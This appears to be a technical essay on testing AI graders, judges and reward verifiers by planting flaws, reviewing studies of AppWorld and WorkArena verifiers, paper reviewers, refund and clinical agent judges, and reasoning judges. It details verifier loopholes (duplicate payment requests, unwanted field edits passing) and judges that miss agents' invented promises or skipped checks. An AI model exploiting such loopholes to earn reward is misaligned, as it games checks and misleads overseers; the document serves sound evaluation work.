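If program A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C, but the same reasoning doesn't hold for "no noticeable loss of quality". Cutting one sentence from a long explanation may do no harm, and neither may cutting the next, but twenty such cuts can remove the whole explanation. Anyone who labels edits as harmless therefore has to decide how much loss to allow, and two sensible people may decide differently, as the annotators of the class diagrams did.

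Four kinds of edit can leave a grader's score unchanged, and only one of them exposes a fault in the grader.

| Kind of edit | Example | Right response from the grader | Effect of counting it as a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A recipe says "large bowl" instead of "big bowl" | Same score | A correct grader gets a miss |
| Improvement | An edit meant to remove content removes a rambling introduction | Same or higher score | A correct grader gets a miss |
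| Flaw outside the task's requirements | A spelling mistake in a calculation, when the user only wants the number | Same score | A correct grader gets a miss, and a rubric writer may add a demand that the user never made |
| Real flaw that the grader cannot see | An agent sends a payment request twice, and the tests check only who received one | Lower score | The miss is genuine, and discarding it makes the grader look better than it is |

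An alteration can accidentally improve the reference response if that response contains a mistake. For example, an operator that reverses a factual statement will correct a false one. A spelling mistake is a flaw by most standards, but whether it belongs in the test depends on the task. Software has a mild version of this problem when a specification leaves something open. *LLMorpheus* notes that a mutant that changes the text of an error message may or may not count as equivalent.

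In software, equivalent mutants left in the count can only lower a score, because no test can kill them. But a judge can mark down a harmless edit, and that mistake counts as a kill. Suppose a set of 100 mutated responses has 80 real flaws and 20 harmless edits that nobody has removed. A careful judge catches 64 of the flaws and marks down none of the harmless edits, so it scores 64%. A fussy judge catches only 56 of the flaws but marks down 16 of the harmless edits, so it scores 72%. The fussy judge ranks higher even though it catches 70% of the real flaws and the careful judge catches 80%.

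### Labelling edits without asking the grader

Reviewing only the survivors and discarding any that seem harmless is risky, because the grader's verdict then determines which edits get a second look. In the extreme case, this makes the test worthless. If a grader catches 1 of 100 planted flaws and the tester discards the other 99 as equivalent because the grader accepted them, the mutation score is 100%.

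*Bounded Loops* (2026) proves a simple result about this for automated gates that accept or reject an AI agent's work. It estimates how often a gate wrongly accepts defective work:

false acceptance rate = defective mutants that the gate accepts / all defective mutants

If the mutation operation alone determines which mutants are defective, and these labels are fixed before the gate runs, the denominator of the gate's detection rate can't depend on the gate. Nobody can then raise the rate by relabeling the mutants it missed as not defective.

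The rule removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make the labels correct. An operator such as "leave out a required field" usually makes a response worse, but labelling by operation marks every altered response as worse. Where possible, it is better to check each edit's effect independently of the grader.

### A worked case: AppWorld and WorkArena

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) took this approach with two benchmarks for AI agents. In AppWorld, an agent operates simulated everyday apps, such as payment and music apps. In WorkArena, it uses a browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Both have verifiers that check the result, and researchers also use the verdicts as rewards in training.

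Abrich started from each benchmark's own correct run of a task and changed one thing by hand. Before calling the verifier, Abrich ran a separate check on the edited run's records to see whether the edit had worked as intended. A run that the verifier accepted counted as a false positive only if it had passed this check.

One edit repeated the run's last write, meaning the last action that created, changed or removed stored data. Abrich applied it to 48 AppWorld tasks, and the verifiers accepted 39 of the edited runs and rejected 9. Repeating an action often changes nothing, as when you follow an artist you already follow, so the very low mutation score of 19% understates how well the verifiers did. AppWorld counts the writes to each table of its database, and in 33 of the 39 accepted runs the repeat added no counted write. It did add one in the other 6, of which three sent a coworker a second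 request for the same share of a dinner bill and three added a song to a queue twice.

The 9 rejected runs had also added writes, so the verifiers caught 9 of the 15 repeats known to have changed the data, a score of 60%. With the same verdicts, counting the doubtful cases as misses gives a score of 19%.

Abrich calls the 33 runs unconfirmed rather than harmless because the check counted writes without comparing the stored values. A repeated "play" command, for instance, could restart a song without adding a record. This third category is sensible because it keeps doubtful runs from counting as either successes or failures of the verifier.

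The 6 false positives occurred because the tests don't detect duplicates. The payment tests match new requests to the expected ones by recipient, so two requests to the same person are counted as one. The music tests compare sets of songs, and a set contains each song only once. Abrich added one assertion to a copy of each test suite, requiring the right number of new payment requests or songs. The modified suites rejected all 6 duplicates and accepted all 6 correct runs.

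The revised tests also accepted 13 earlier runs by real agents that the original tests had accepted. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked to. Whether the tests should have rejected that run depends on a requirement the task leaves unstated, that everything else stays as it was, which computer scientists call a frame condition. A tester has to decide whether this condition is part of the task before calling the edit a flaw.

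In WorkArena, the correction instead reduced the number of misses. One operator left out a form field, and the verifier accepted 9 of the 11 edited runs that it graded. In all 9, the form had already filled the field with the requested value, so the saved record was correct. Labelling the runs by operation would have wrongly counted these as misses. A narrower version of the operator left out only fields whose default value was wrong, and the verifiers rejected all 16 of those runs.

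WorkArena also had a real flaw in how it checked for unwanted changes. In 36 runs, Abrich filled in a field that the task never mentioned, and the verifier accepted all 36 when it was called after the form was submitted. WorkArena has a safeguard against this, a script in the web page that sets a flag when an unrelated field changes. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag usually disappears before the verifier reads it. Running the verifier after each field helped only partly, since it still gave full reward to all 8 runs that filled in an extra text or reference field last. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

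An independent check can also go wrong. Abrich originally counted nine further runs, on hardware forms, as confirmed false positives. But the test code had overwritten the verifier's expected serial number, so the verifier accepted records it would otherwise have rejected. No automatic step caught the error, and Abrich withdrew the runs after finding it by reading the code.

These counts don't estimate how often the verifiers fail in general, because Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' source code. The three variants of a task also nearly always get the same verdict, so the 6 AppWorld false positives amount to two loopholes. One of these loopholes affects training, because three published reinforcement learning methods train on a set of tasks that includes the dinner payments. Their formulas would give the duplicate request the same maximum reward as the correct run, which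 wouldn't teach a policy either to send duplicates or to stop sending them. Abrich did not train a policy to find out how often this happens.

### Planted errors in research papers

To judge whether edits made an argument worse, people can read a sample of them, since counting rows in a database can't settle the question. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read a sample from a set of 3,365 errors planted in 74 research papers to test automated reviewers.

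One language model wrote the errors and another filtered them with four questions:

- Does the altered passage make sense when read alone?
- Does the paper contain something specific to judge it against, or is the flaw evident from the passage itself?
- Does the alteration contradict that evidence or introduce a clear flaw in method?
- Is the change merely cosmetic, like a renamed variable or a typo?

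An edit passed the filter only if the answers to the first three questions were yes and the answer to the last was no. The questions are meant to separate harmless edits from real errors without relying on the reviewers being tested, but the filter is itself a language model and may share their blind spots.

One of the researchers then examined 40 of the surviving edits by hand, 10 from each of four types, and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors, and 5 to be ambiguous. The 33 valid errors were 9 in logic, 9 in experimental design, 8 small mathematical edits, and 7 false claims.

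Some of the bad edits were mechanical accidents. One was supposed to change the size of a number but replaced only part of it, leaving two powers of ten side by side. More careful software would prevent these. Others introduced claims that nothing in the paper contradicted, so they were unsupported but not demonstrably wrong. These are harder to deal with, because the paper may not contain enough information to tell whether the new version is worse.

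This uncertainty is large enough to affect the headline result. The best automated reviewer, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors in a subset of 24 papers. If 17.5% of those errors were invalid, as in the audit, and the reviewer flagged none of the invalid ones, it caught 71.6 / 82.5 = 87% of the real ones. If it flagged every invalid one, it caught only (71.6 − 17.5) / 82.5 = 66%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. The audit also sampled only 40 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid errors runs from about 68% to 91%. Only one person labelled them, so the audit can't show how often a second reader would have disagreed.

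Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a larger audit by subject experts is needed. Until then, differences of a few points between reviewers on such a test shouldn't be given much importance unless the reviewers treat the invalid edits alike.

### Harmless edits as controls

A program's tests will pass an equivalent mutant every time, so running them on it is a waste of computing time. Running a judge on a harmless edit is informative, because the judge may change its score when it shouldn't. The edit then works like a placebo in a drug trial. If a judge lowers the score for 60% of responses with planted flaws, that result is impressive if it lowers the score for 5% of harmlessly reworded ones, and nearly meaningless if it lowers the score for 55%. (False alarms on unaltered responses are a related problem, but here the response has changed and only its quality has stayed the same.)

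An early example is FBI, a test set that Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its own answers in 22 ways, such as changing a number, breaking a calculation or ignoring a formatting instruction. Annotators compared each damaged answer with the original and marked the edit as valid, invalid or "score invariant". An edit was valid only if it should lower the answer's score.

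Doddapaneni and colleagues kept the edits that should not change the score as controls and added paraphrases written by Gemini-1.5-Pro, a sample of which people checked. The final set has 2,400 altered answers, including 516 controls. Even with the best models and prompts, the judges of that time missed more than half of the drops in quality on average. They sometimes described the error correctly in their explanation but left the score unchanged.

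*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a reusable tool for making this comparison. The tool rewrites a response so that it should get the opposite verdict. Separately, it makes versions that should get the same verdict, by changing the layout, paraphrasing, or making the response longer or shorter. It also has the judge grade identical copies as a baseline, since a judge that grades the same text inconsistently will also seem to react to harmless edits.

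Dev and colleagues tested four judge models on several benchmarks. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is unsafe, and on PERSUADE they score a school pupil's essay from 1 to 6. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

| Version of the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
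| Changed layout (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting harm judges' performance more than changes in wording. The results on identical copies support this only for HarmBench, where judges did worse on every layout test than on identical copies, but did not do worse on paraphrases. On PERSUADE, matching one exact score out of six is hard, and judges did about as badly on identical copies as on reformatted ones, so the low figures for layout probably have little to do with layout. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing harmed performance more than any other harmless edit.

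The FORTRESS column also shows why the test needs controls. The judges gave the reversed verdict on 50% of the responses that deserved it, but also on 42.5% of the paraphrases, which didn't. On this evidence, planting a real violation made the reversed verdict only slightly more likely than rewording the response did. The evidence is thin, however, with just ten source responses from each of these three benchmarks.

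Controls need checking as much as planted flaws do. A paraphrase of a factual answer can easily preserve everything that matters, but PERSUADE measures how well a pupil writes. If a language model rewrites a clumsy essay in better prose, the essay deserves a higher score, and a judge that gives it one will fail the test. Longer versions have a similar problem, because the harness requests additional explanation, which a reader may find useful. Dev and colleagues' reviewers accepted the edits for these benchmarks without changes. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a new violation.

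The direction of a scoring error also matters when a grader supplies rewards. The harness reports only whether the verdict matched the expected one, so on PERSUADE a score that is too high counts the same as one that is too low. A judge that lowers the score for a harmless layout change mostly adds noise to training, while one that raises it lets the policy earn reward without improving its answers.

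## When has a grader caught a flaw, rather than just scored low?

If a judge gives a mutated response 62 out of 100 and its clean parent 61, it hasn't caught the planted flaw, even though 62 looks like a low score. A test of `larger` avoids this ambiguity because it either passes or fails. Anyone who tests a grader has to define what counts as a catch, and a poor definition can rank a useless judge first.

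### Four definitions of a catch

In the formulas below, S(p) is the score of the clean parent and S(m) is the score of the mutated response. The tester chooses the cutoff c and the minimum drop d.

| Definition | The grader catches the flaw if | Who does well without detecting anything |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | S(m) < c | A harsh grader |
| Drop | S(p) − S(m) ≥ d | An erratic grader, or one that marks down any edit |
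| Comparison | It sees both versions and prefers p | A grader that guesses, half the time |
| Naming | One of its complaints about m describes the planted flaw | A grader that complains about everything |

Measuring how far the score drops from the clean original to the flawed version helps separate catching a flaw from scoring low in general, because a harsh grader scores both versions low. A cutoff is the obvious choice for a grader that only passes or fails a response, but it would credit a grader that fails everything with catching every flaw.

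A grader's score can drop through noise alone, even when the response hasn't changed. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and each has an independent 3% chance of scoring lower when the judge rereads the same response. Then about 26% of unchanged responses (1 − 0.97^10) will lose marks on at least one criterion. One of the two parts of Mubric's definition accepts a drop on any single criterion, so it becomes easier to meet by chance as the rubric grows.

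Asking the grader to compare the original and flawed responses directly avoids having to choose a minimum score drop. But this is easier than a reward grader's usual task, because the changed sentence stands out when the two versions are side by side, and in training the grader typically scores each response alone. A preference for the original also doesn't show whether the flaw would lower the score by one point or fifty.

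Requiring a grader to name the flaw comes closest to what a careful human reviewer does, but it favours graders that list many complaints. A grader can also describe a flaw correctly and still give full marks, as Doddapaneni and colleagues found with some they tested.

### Reach, infect, propagate

Software testers break the catching of a fault into steps. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) lists four things that a test must do:

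1. Run the faulty statement (reach).
2. Cause the program to enter a wrong state (infect).
3. Carry the wrong state through to the output (propagate).
4. Check the part of the output that is wrong (reveal).

The surviving mutants of `larger` show how a test can fail at different steps.

| Mutant | Test | Reach | Infect | Propagate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return b` becomes `return a` | `larger(5, 3)` | No, the function has already returned 5 | | |
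| `return b` becomes `return a` | `larger(4, 4)` | Yes | No, both values are 4 | |
| `return b` becomes `return a` | `larger(2, 7)` | Yes | Yes | Yes, it returns 2 |
| `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | `larger(4, 4)` | Yes | Yes, the condition is true instead of false | No, it returns 4 either way |

Each step is a condition on the inputs, so combining them shows which tests would kill a mutant. For the mutant that always returns `a`, a test reaches the changed line if a ≤ b and infects the program if a ≠ b. A test therefore kills this mutant exactly when a < b, so the missing test needs such an input. For the `>=` mutant, infection requires a = b and propagation requires a ≠ b. No input satisfies both, so the mutant is equivalent. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) derives the same kind of conditions for a function that returns the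 smaller of two numbers.

A test weakly kills a mutant if it runs the changed code and alters the program's internal state. A strong kill also requires a wrong output. *Weak Mutation Testing and Completeness of Test Sets* (Howden, 1982) proposed the weaker standard, under which `larger(4, 4)` kills the `>=` mutant even though the change never affects the function's output.

The last step, checking the right part of the output, matters a lot in practice. Du, Palepu and Jones (2025), in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, found that existing tests could detect up to 84% of the surviving mutants in their study if developers just added assertions. Abrich repaired the AppWorld tests in this way, by adding one assertion about duplicates.

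The steps carry over to a rubric grader fairly directly.

| Step | In a program | In a grader | Possible repair if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The test runs the changed line | The flaw lies in what the grader reads | Give the grader more to read |
| Infect | A value or condition is wrong | The verdict on some criterion changes | Reword or add a criterion, or change the judge |
| Propagate | The output is wrong | The total reward falls | Change the weights |

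Revealing the fault is not a separate step, because the training algorithm uses the total directly. The "infect" row is also less precise than in software, because a debugger can show whether a variable took a wrong value, but a judge's internal state is much harder to inspect. Testers therefore rely mostly on the judge's verdicts and written explanations.

### A detected flaw that barely moves the reward

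For example, a user asks how to clean a mouldy shower with bleach. The mutation operator deletes from the answer the warning against mixing bleach with other cleaning products, which can produce toxic gas.

| Criterion | Weight | Clean parent | Mutated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives steps that remove the mould | 8 | Met | Met |
| Lists what to buy | 6 | Met | Met |
| Puts the steps in a workable order | 4 | Met | Met |
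| Warns against mixing bleach with other products | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Stays under 200 words | 1 | Met | Met |

The judge correctly marked the warning as missing, so anyone who counts detections by criterion will record a kill. But the reward falls only from 20/20 = 1.00 to 19/20 = 0.95. A response that includes the warning but omits the shopping list scores 14/20 = 0.70, so the dangerous answer earns a much higher reward than the incomplete one. If the training setup counts any score of 0.8 or above as a pass, the planted flaw has no effect on the reward.

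Two score changes can also cancel out. If the clean parent had been slightly over 200 words, deleting the warning could have brought it under the limit. Both versions would then score 0.95, even though the judge detected the missing warning.

Mubric's rule would count the deleted warning as detected, because losing all credit on any one criterion is enough. That suits Yang and colleagues, who want to know whether the rubric covers a flaw at all. To validate a reward, a tester should also report how far the total score fell. In the bleach example, the fault is in the weights, so adding criteria or using a better judge wouldn't fix it.

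### Why detection needs a control

Suppose grader A flags 90 of 100 mutated responses as flawed and grader B flags 60. A looks much better until both graders see the clean parents, of which A flags 70 and B flags 5. Paired discrimination subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of mutated responses flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

Grader A gets 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and grader B gets 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. A also flagged the parents of at least 60 of the mutated responses it flagged, so the planted flaw can't explain those flags.

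Only the pairs with different verdicts affect the result. If grader A flags both versions in 60 pairs, only the mutated version in 30 and only the parent in 10, its discrimination is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.20. The 10 reversed pairs are subtracted because a grader that flags at random will flag only the parent about as often as only the mutated version.

The same idea works for the other definitions of a catch. If a catch means a drop in score of at least d, the tester can score the clean parent twice and count how often the second score is lower by at least d. If a catch means naming the flaw, the tester can check how often a complaint about the clean parent happens to match the planted flaw.

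Paired discrimination needs to be read alongside the two rates it comes from. A grader that flags 95% of mutated responses and 40% of clean parents also gets 0.55, the same as B, but it catches far more flaws and raises eight times as many false alarms. Which grader makes the better reward depends on how missed flaws and false alarms each affect learning.

### Recall without detection

An experiment with simulated customer support shows how misleading the raw catch rate can be. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a script that handles refund requests correctly: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. Mohammadi then planted one fault in each of 300 runs, with 50 runs for each of six fault types, and added 100 clean runs. Because the script is correct by design, every label is known without annotation.

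Four of the fault types leave the final reply unchanged. For instance, the agent may refund a customer without checking eligibility and send the same message it would have sent after checking. A judge that reads only the request and the reply gets identical input for the faulty run and its clean parent, so it can't tell them apart, however capable it is.

A 14-billion-parameter judge in this position had zero paired discrimination on all four types, yet it flagged 34%, 34%, 74% and 76% of them, respectively. Without the paired result, the last two rates would make it look like a fairly good detector of skipped checks and wrong refund amounts.

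The judge was reacting to the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund and 10 of 17 in which the shop deducted a restocking fee, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only in runs where a refund is due, which this judge tends to flag even when they are clean.

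The control has to use the parents of the mutated runs, meaning the clean runs the faults were inserted into. Over all six fault types, the judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, a difference of 28 percentage points. The difference falls to 16 points when each faulty run is compared with its own parent, because the faults are concentrated in scenarios where the judge flags even clean runs more often.

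| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reads only the reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B judge has the highest recall in the table but is useless as a detector, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its 400 explanations contain only 15 distinct texts. Its F1 score of 0.85 looks respectable because three quarters of the runs were faulty, so flagging every run would score well.

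In 222 of the 297 faulty runs that this judge flagged, it named the exact step at which Mohammadi had planted the fault. A test that measured only whether the judge located the flaw would therefore have scored it at about 75%, even though a reward based on its verdicts would be nearly the same for every run.

Raw recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the judge's recall on the four invisible fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, even though the faults and the judge's input had not changed. Its discrimination was zero both times.

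These are small, fairly old models, and stronger ones would presumably do better on faults they can see. The zero for invisible faults applies to any judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply. (The planted faults also have a different mix from those an agent makes by itself.)

### What the judge reads and what it checks

The 14B judge that was given every step flagged all 200 of the faults that were invisible in the reply, and none of the 100 clean runs. Because its instructions had changed along with the information it received, Mohammadi also tested the missing combinations of the two. When the judge was given every step but the prompt asked only whether the reply gave a reason to suspect a fault, discrimination on those 200 faults was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the prompt asked for a check of each step. The judge still caught every refund that was unchecked or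 for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. The judge needed access to the steps to detect these faults, and for some of them it also needed a prompt to check each step.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports similar results on a larger scale, using a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in correct runs of agents that look up patients and order tests or drugs. The faults include a tenfold dose error, an order for the wrong patient and a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight judges, all told to check each step, received different amounts of the run.

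| What the judges saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| Also the system's replies | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

The second column of results is more surprising than the first, because judges that saw only the final answer had no discrimination even when the fault changed that answer. If an agent reports a potassium level of 4.1 instead of 3.1, the answer is plausible, and only the laboratory record shows that it is wrong. For misreported values like this, also showing judges the system's replies raised discrimination by 0.64. So to catch a flaw, a grader has to see both the flaw and whatever it needs for comparison.

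More input didn't always help. Showing the grader the agent's own reasoning reduced its discrimination on misreported values by 0.18 and brought no overall gain. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, though a confident explanation could easily make a wrong number more convincing.

Ghafouri also added 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, and these had little effect on the judges. The judges therefore seem to have responded to the faults rather than to signs of editing.

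### Noticing a flaw and passing it anyway

Judges sometimes notice a planted flaw but accept the answer anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. These look like weak kills in mutation testing, because the flaw affected the explanation but not the verdict.

Mohammadi found the same pattern with invented promises. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but ended its reply with a made-up sentence, such as a claim to have cancelled the customer's subscription when no subscription appeared in the run. The judge that checked every step passed 41 of these runs. By a keyword count, the judge mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it in 11 of its 41 explanations.

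Whether the judge caught a flaw depended almost entirely on wording. Of the four invented sentences Mohammadi used, the judge flagged the one that offered a €10 voucher as an apology 8 times out of 8, and the other three once in 42 runs. The reported detection rate for unsupported promises would therefore have ranged from almost zero to perfect, depending on which of these sentences the test included.

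Other information in the prompt can also make a grader miss a visible flaw. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. Given only the descriptions of the two standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such answers. When the prompt also included a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, the model caught 1 of the 24, even though the evidence of replacement was still in the prompt.

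In those cases, a judge had sometimes detected the problem without reporting it. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with an added option to report that the record conflicts with the evidence. Gemini used the option on 14 of the 24 answers, but it still never reported that the cited standard had been replaced. The other three judges rarely or never used it. A tester who counts only verdicts can't distinguish a judge that misses a flaw from one that detects it but bases its verdict on something else, and the two need different fixes.

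When a grader's explanation mentions a flaw but its score doesn't change, whether to count that as a catch depends on the purpose of the test. The explanation is useful for debugging the grader, because it suggests that the instructions for turning findings into a verdict are at fault. If the grader is being tested as a reward, the explanation has no value unless the score changes too.

### Matching complaints to planted flaws

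The class-diagram experiment by Delcourt and colleagues automates the naming definition by comparing the judge's complaints with the one-sentence description of the defect that each of its 11 mutation operators produces. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The closer two sentences are in meaning, the higher their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The rule for a kill is:

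killed if the highest similarity between the defect and any complaint ≥ 0.55

On the judgments labelled by hand, the rule found 95% of the true matches, and 86% of the matches it reported were true. All of those judgments came from gpt-5-mini, so the rule may work less well on judges that describe flaws differently.

Across the 547 mutants, the six configurations (three judge models with two prompts each) killed 82.4%. They caught 97.8% of the attributes inserted from an unrelated domain, which are easy to spot, but only 62.3% of deleted attributes. The overall score therefore depends heavily on how many easy mutants the set contains.

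The mutation results agreed with the hand evaluation on 11 of 15 orderings, but this is weak evidence that they mean anything, since two unrelated rankings of six items would agree on 11 or more about 14% of the time. The correlation between the two measures was 0.62, and with only six pairs of numbers it would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Perfect agreement would have been surprising anyway, since the mutation results measure success at finding planted defects and the hand evaluation measures success at avoiding bad complaints.

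The results for gpt-5-mini suggested that counting kills favours verbose judges, and a rough calculation shows that the effect could be large. Suppose each irrelevant complaint has a 5% chance of being similar enough to the planted defect to count as a kill. A judge that makes 5 irrelevant complaints then gets a false kill 23% of the time, and one that makes 20 gets it 64% of the time.

One control would be to apply the same rule to the judge's complaints about the unaltered parent diagram. If "the class Library is missing" matches a complaint about a diagram that contains the class Library, the match is spurious. Delcourt and colleagues had already collected judgments of ten unaltered diagrams, so the check would have needed no further judging for those ten.

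Shah and colleagues required judges to name the flaw and also used this kind of control. The judges had to pick a reason for each complaint from a fixed list, and a catch counted only if the reason was that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. For the control, they kept the answer but changed the date in the question to one before the replacement, which made the citation correct.

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, close to the rate of much stronger judges. But it also flagged 43 of 48 correct citations as invalid because of their date, so its discrimination (catch rate minus false-alarm rate) was −2 percentage points. It apparently flagged old documents without comparing dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms to 5.

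Having judges choose a reason from a fixed list made them look worse on outdated answers and better on correct ones. Gemini, given only the citation and not the text of either standard, flagged all 24 outdated answers in the pilot but gave the right reason for only 11. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged some problem in 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but none of its objections was about whether the standard was current.

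### When a right answer hides wrong reasoning

When a planted flaw affects more than one thing a judge looks at, catching the flaw doesn't show which of them the judge was checking. This matters for judges of mathematical reasoning, because a broken step often leads to a wrong answer, which is much easier to spot than the step itself.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) separates catching a flaw from just scoring low. CoT-Pass@k measures how often a model solves a problem within k attempts, counting an attempt only if the final answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. The judge is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions to problems from competitions and school exams in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered versions of each with simple text edits. Three judge models read every version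 three times and decided by majority.

| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Reasoning untouched, wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer put throughout the solution | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any of the judges. In the remaining version, Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and pasted the right answer onto the end, which reduced acceptance by only 8, 6 and 3 points for the three judges. Changing only the final answer reduced it by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6, but R1-distill, the judge originally used for CoT-Pass@k, still accepted most of the wrong answers.

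In the last row of the table, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions more often when the wrong answer appeared throughout than when it appeared only at the end, even though putting it throughout damages more of the mathematics. They appear to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. R1-distill accepted the more damaged version less often, so this explanation doesn't fit it.

V4-Flash rejected most of the wrong answers but almost none of the wrong steps. Averaging over the four kinds of edit would hide this difference, because the overall rejection rate of about 45% makes V4-Flash look like a mediocre but working check on reasoning. It would add very little to a reward that already compares the answer with a known one.

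CoT-Pass@k behaves as these results would predict. Requiring the judge's approval lowered the score at 64 attempts by an average of 19.7 points on an older generation of models and 4.1 points on newer ones. For one of the newer models, the difference was zero on all four sets of problems. When most of a model's correct answers come with reasoning that agrees with them, the judge approves at least one solution to nearly every problem the model solves.

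Some of the edits may have been nearly harmless. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, and a lenient judge could reasonably treat an isolated wrong digit as a slip. Such leniency doesn't explain why two of the judges accepted wrong answers more readily when the reasoning repeated them. It would still help to have someone read a sample of the changed steps, because this test gives the same score to a judge that ignores a typing error and one that ignores a broken derivation.

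## What does a mutation score say about a grader?

A mutation score is an average, like V4-Flash's 45% rejection rate, so it depends on which flaws the tester planted and how many of each.

### The mix of flaws sets the score

Suppose a grader catches 95% of easy flaws, such as a garbled number, and 30% of hard ones, such as a missing safety warning. If 80 of 100 mutated responses have easy flaws and 20 have hard ones, it catches 76 + 6 = 82 of them, a score of 82%. If half the flaws were easy and half were hard, the same grader would score 62.5%.

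score = sum over flaw types of (share of mutants × detection rate)

The mix of flaws can also change which grader scores higher. A second grader that catches 85% of easy flaws and 60% of hard ones would score 80% on the first mix, slightly below the first grader's 82%. On the even mix it would score 72.5%, well above the first grader. The first grader scores higher only if more than three quarters of the flaws are easy.

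In software, the mix of mutants depends mostly on what the code looks like. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, counted almost 17 million mutants at Google. Of these, 68% deleted a statement or block and only 1.8% replaced an arithmetic operator, because nearly every line contains something to delete and few lines contain arithmetic. The developers of the Java tool PIT advise against tracking a codebase's mutation score at all because, as Pitest's *Less is more* points out, you can raise it by switching on more operators. Goran Petrović, who built Google's system, says in SE Radio's *Goran Petrovic on Mutation Testing at Google* (2024) that no two tools he has seen make the same mutants from the same code, so scores aren't comparable across tools, or even across runs of one tool.

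Graders have the same problem. A score that used each of Mubric's operators equally often would give factuality six times the weight of conciseness, a ratio that nobody chose. Anyone who needs a single number should choose the weights deliberately, for example by how much harm each flaw does, and publish the separate rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Counting the same flaw several times

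Even within one flaw type, some mutants add nothing. Google's operator for comparisons can replace `a > b` in five ways. Here is what each does to `larger` under the original two tests, `larger(5, 3)` and `larger(4, 4)`.

| `a > b` becomes | The mutant returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `a < b` | The smaller number | Killed |
| `a <= b` | The smaller number | Killed |
| `false` | Always `b` | Killed |
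| `true` | Always `a` | Survives |
| `a >= b` | The larger number | Survives, because it is equivalent |

The mutation score is 3 / (5 − 1) = 75%. The same two tests scored 50% with the three earlier mutants, although the gap in the tests is the same.

The first two mutants are duplicates, since both return the smaller number. They are also redundant given the `true` mutant, because any test that kills it has a second number larger than the first, and every such test also kills the first two. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one test kills A and every test that kills A also kills B. The `true` and `false` mutants each subsume the first two, and neither subsumes the other, so a set of tests that kills those two kills all four.

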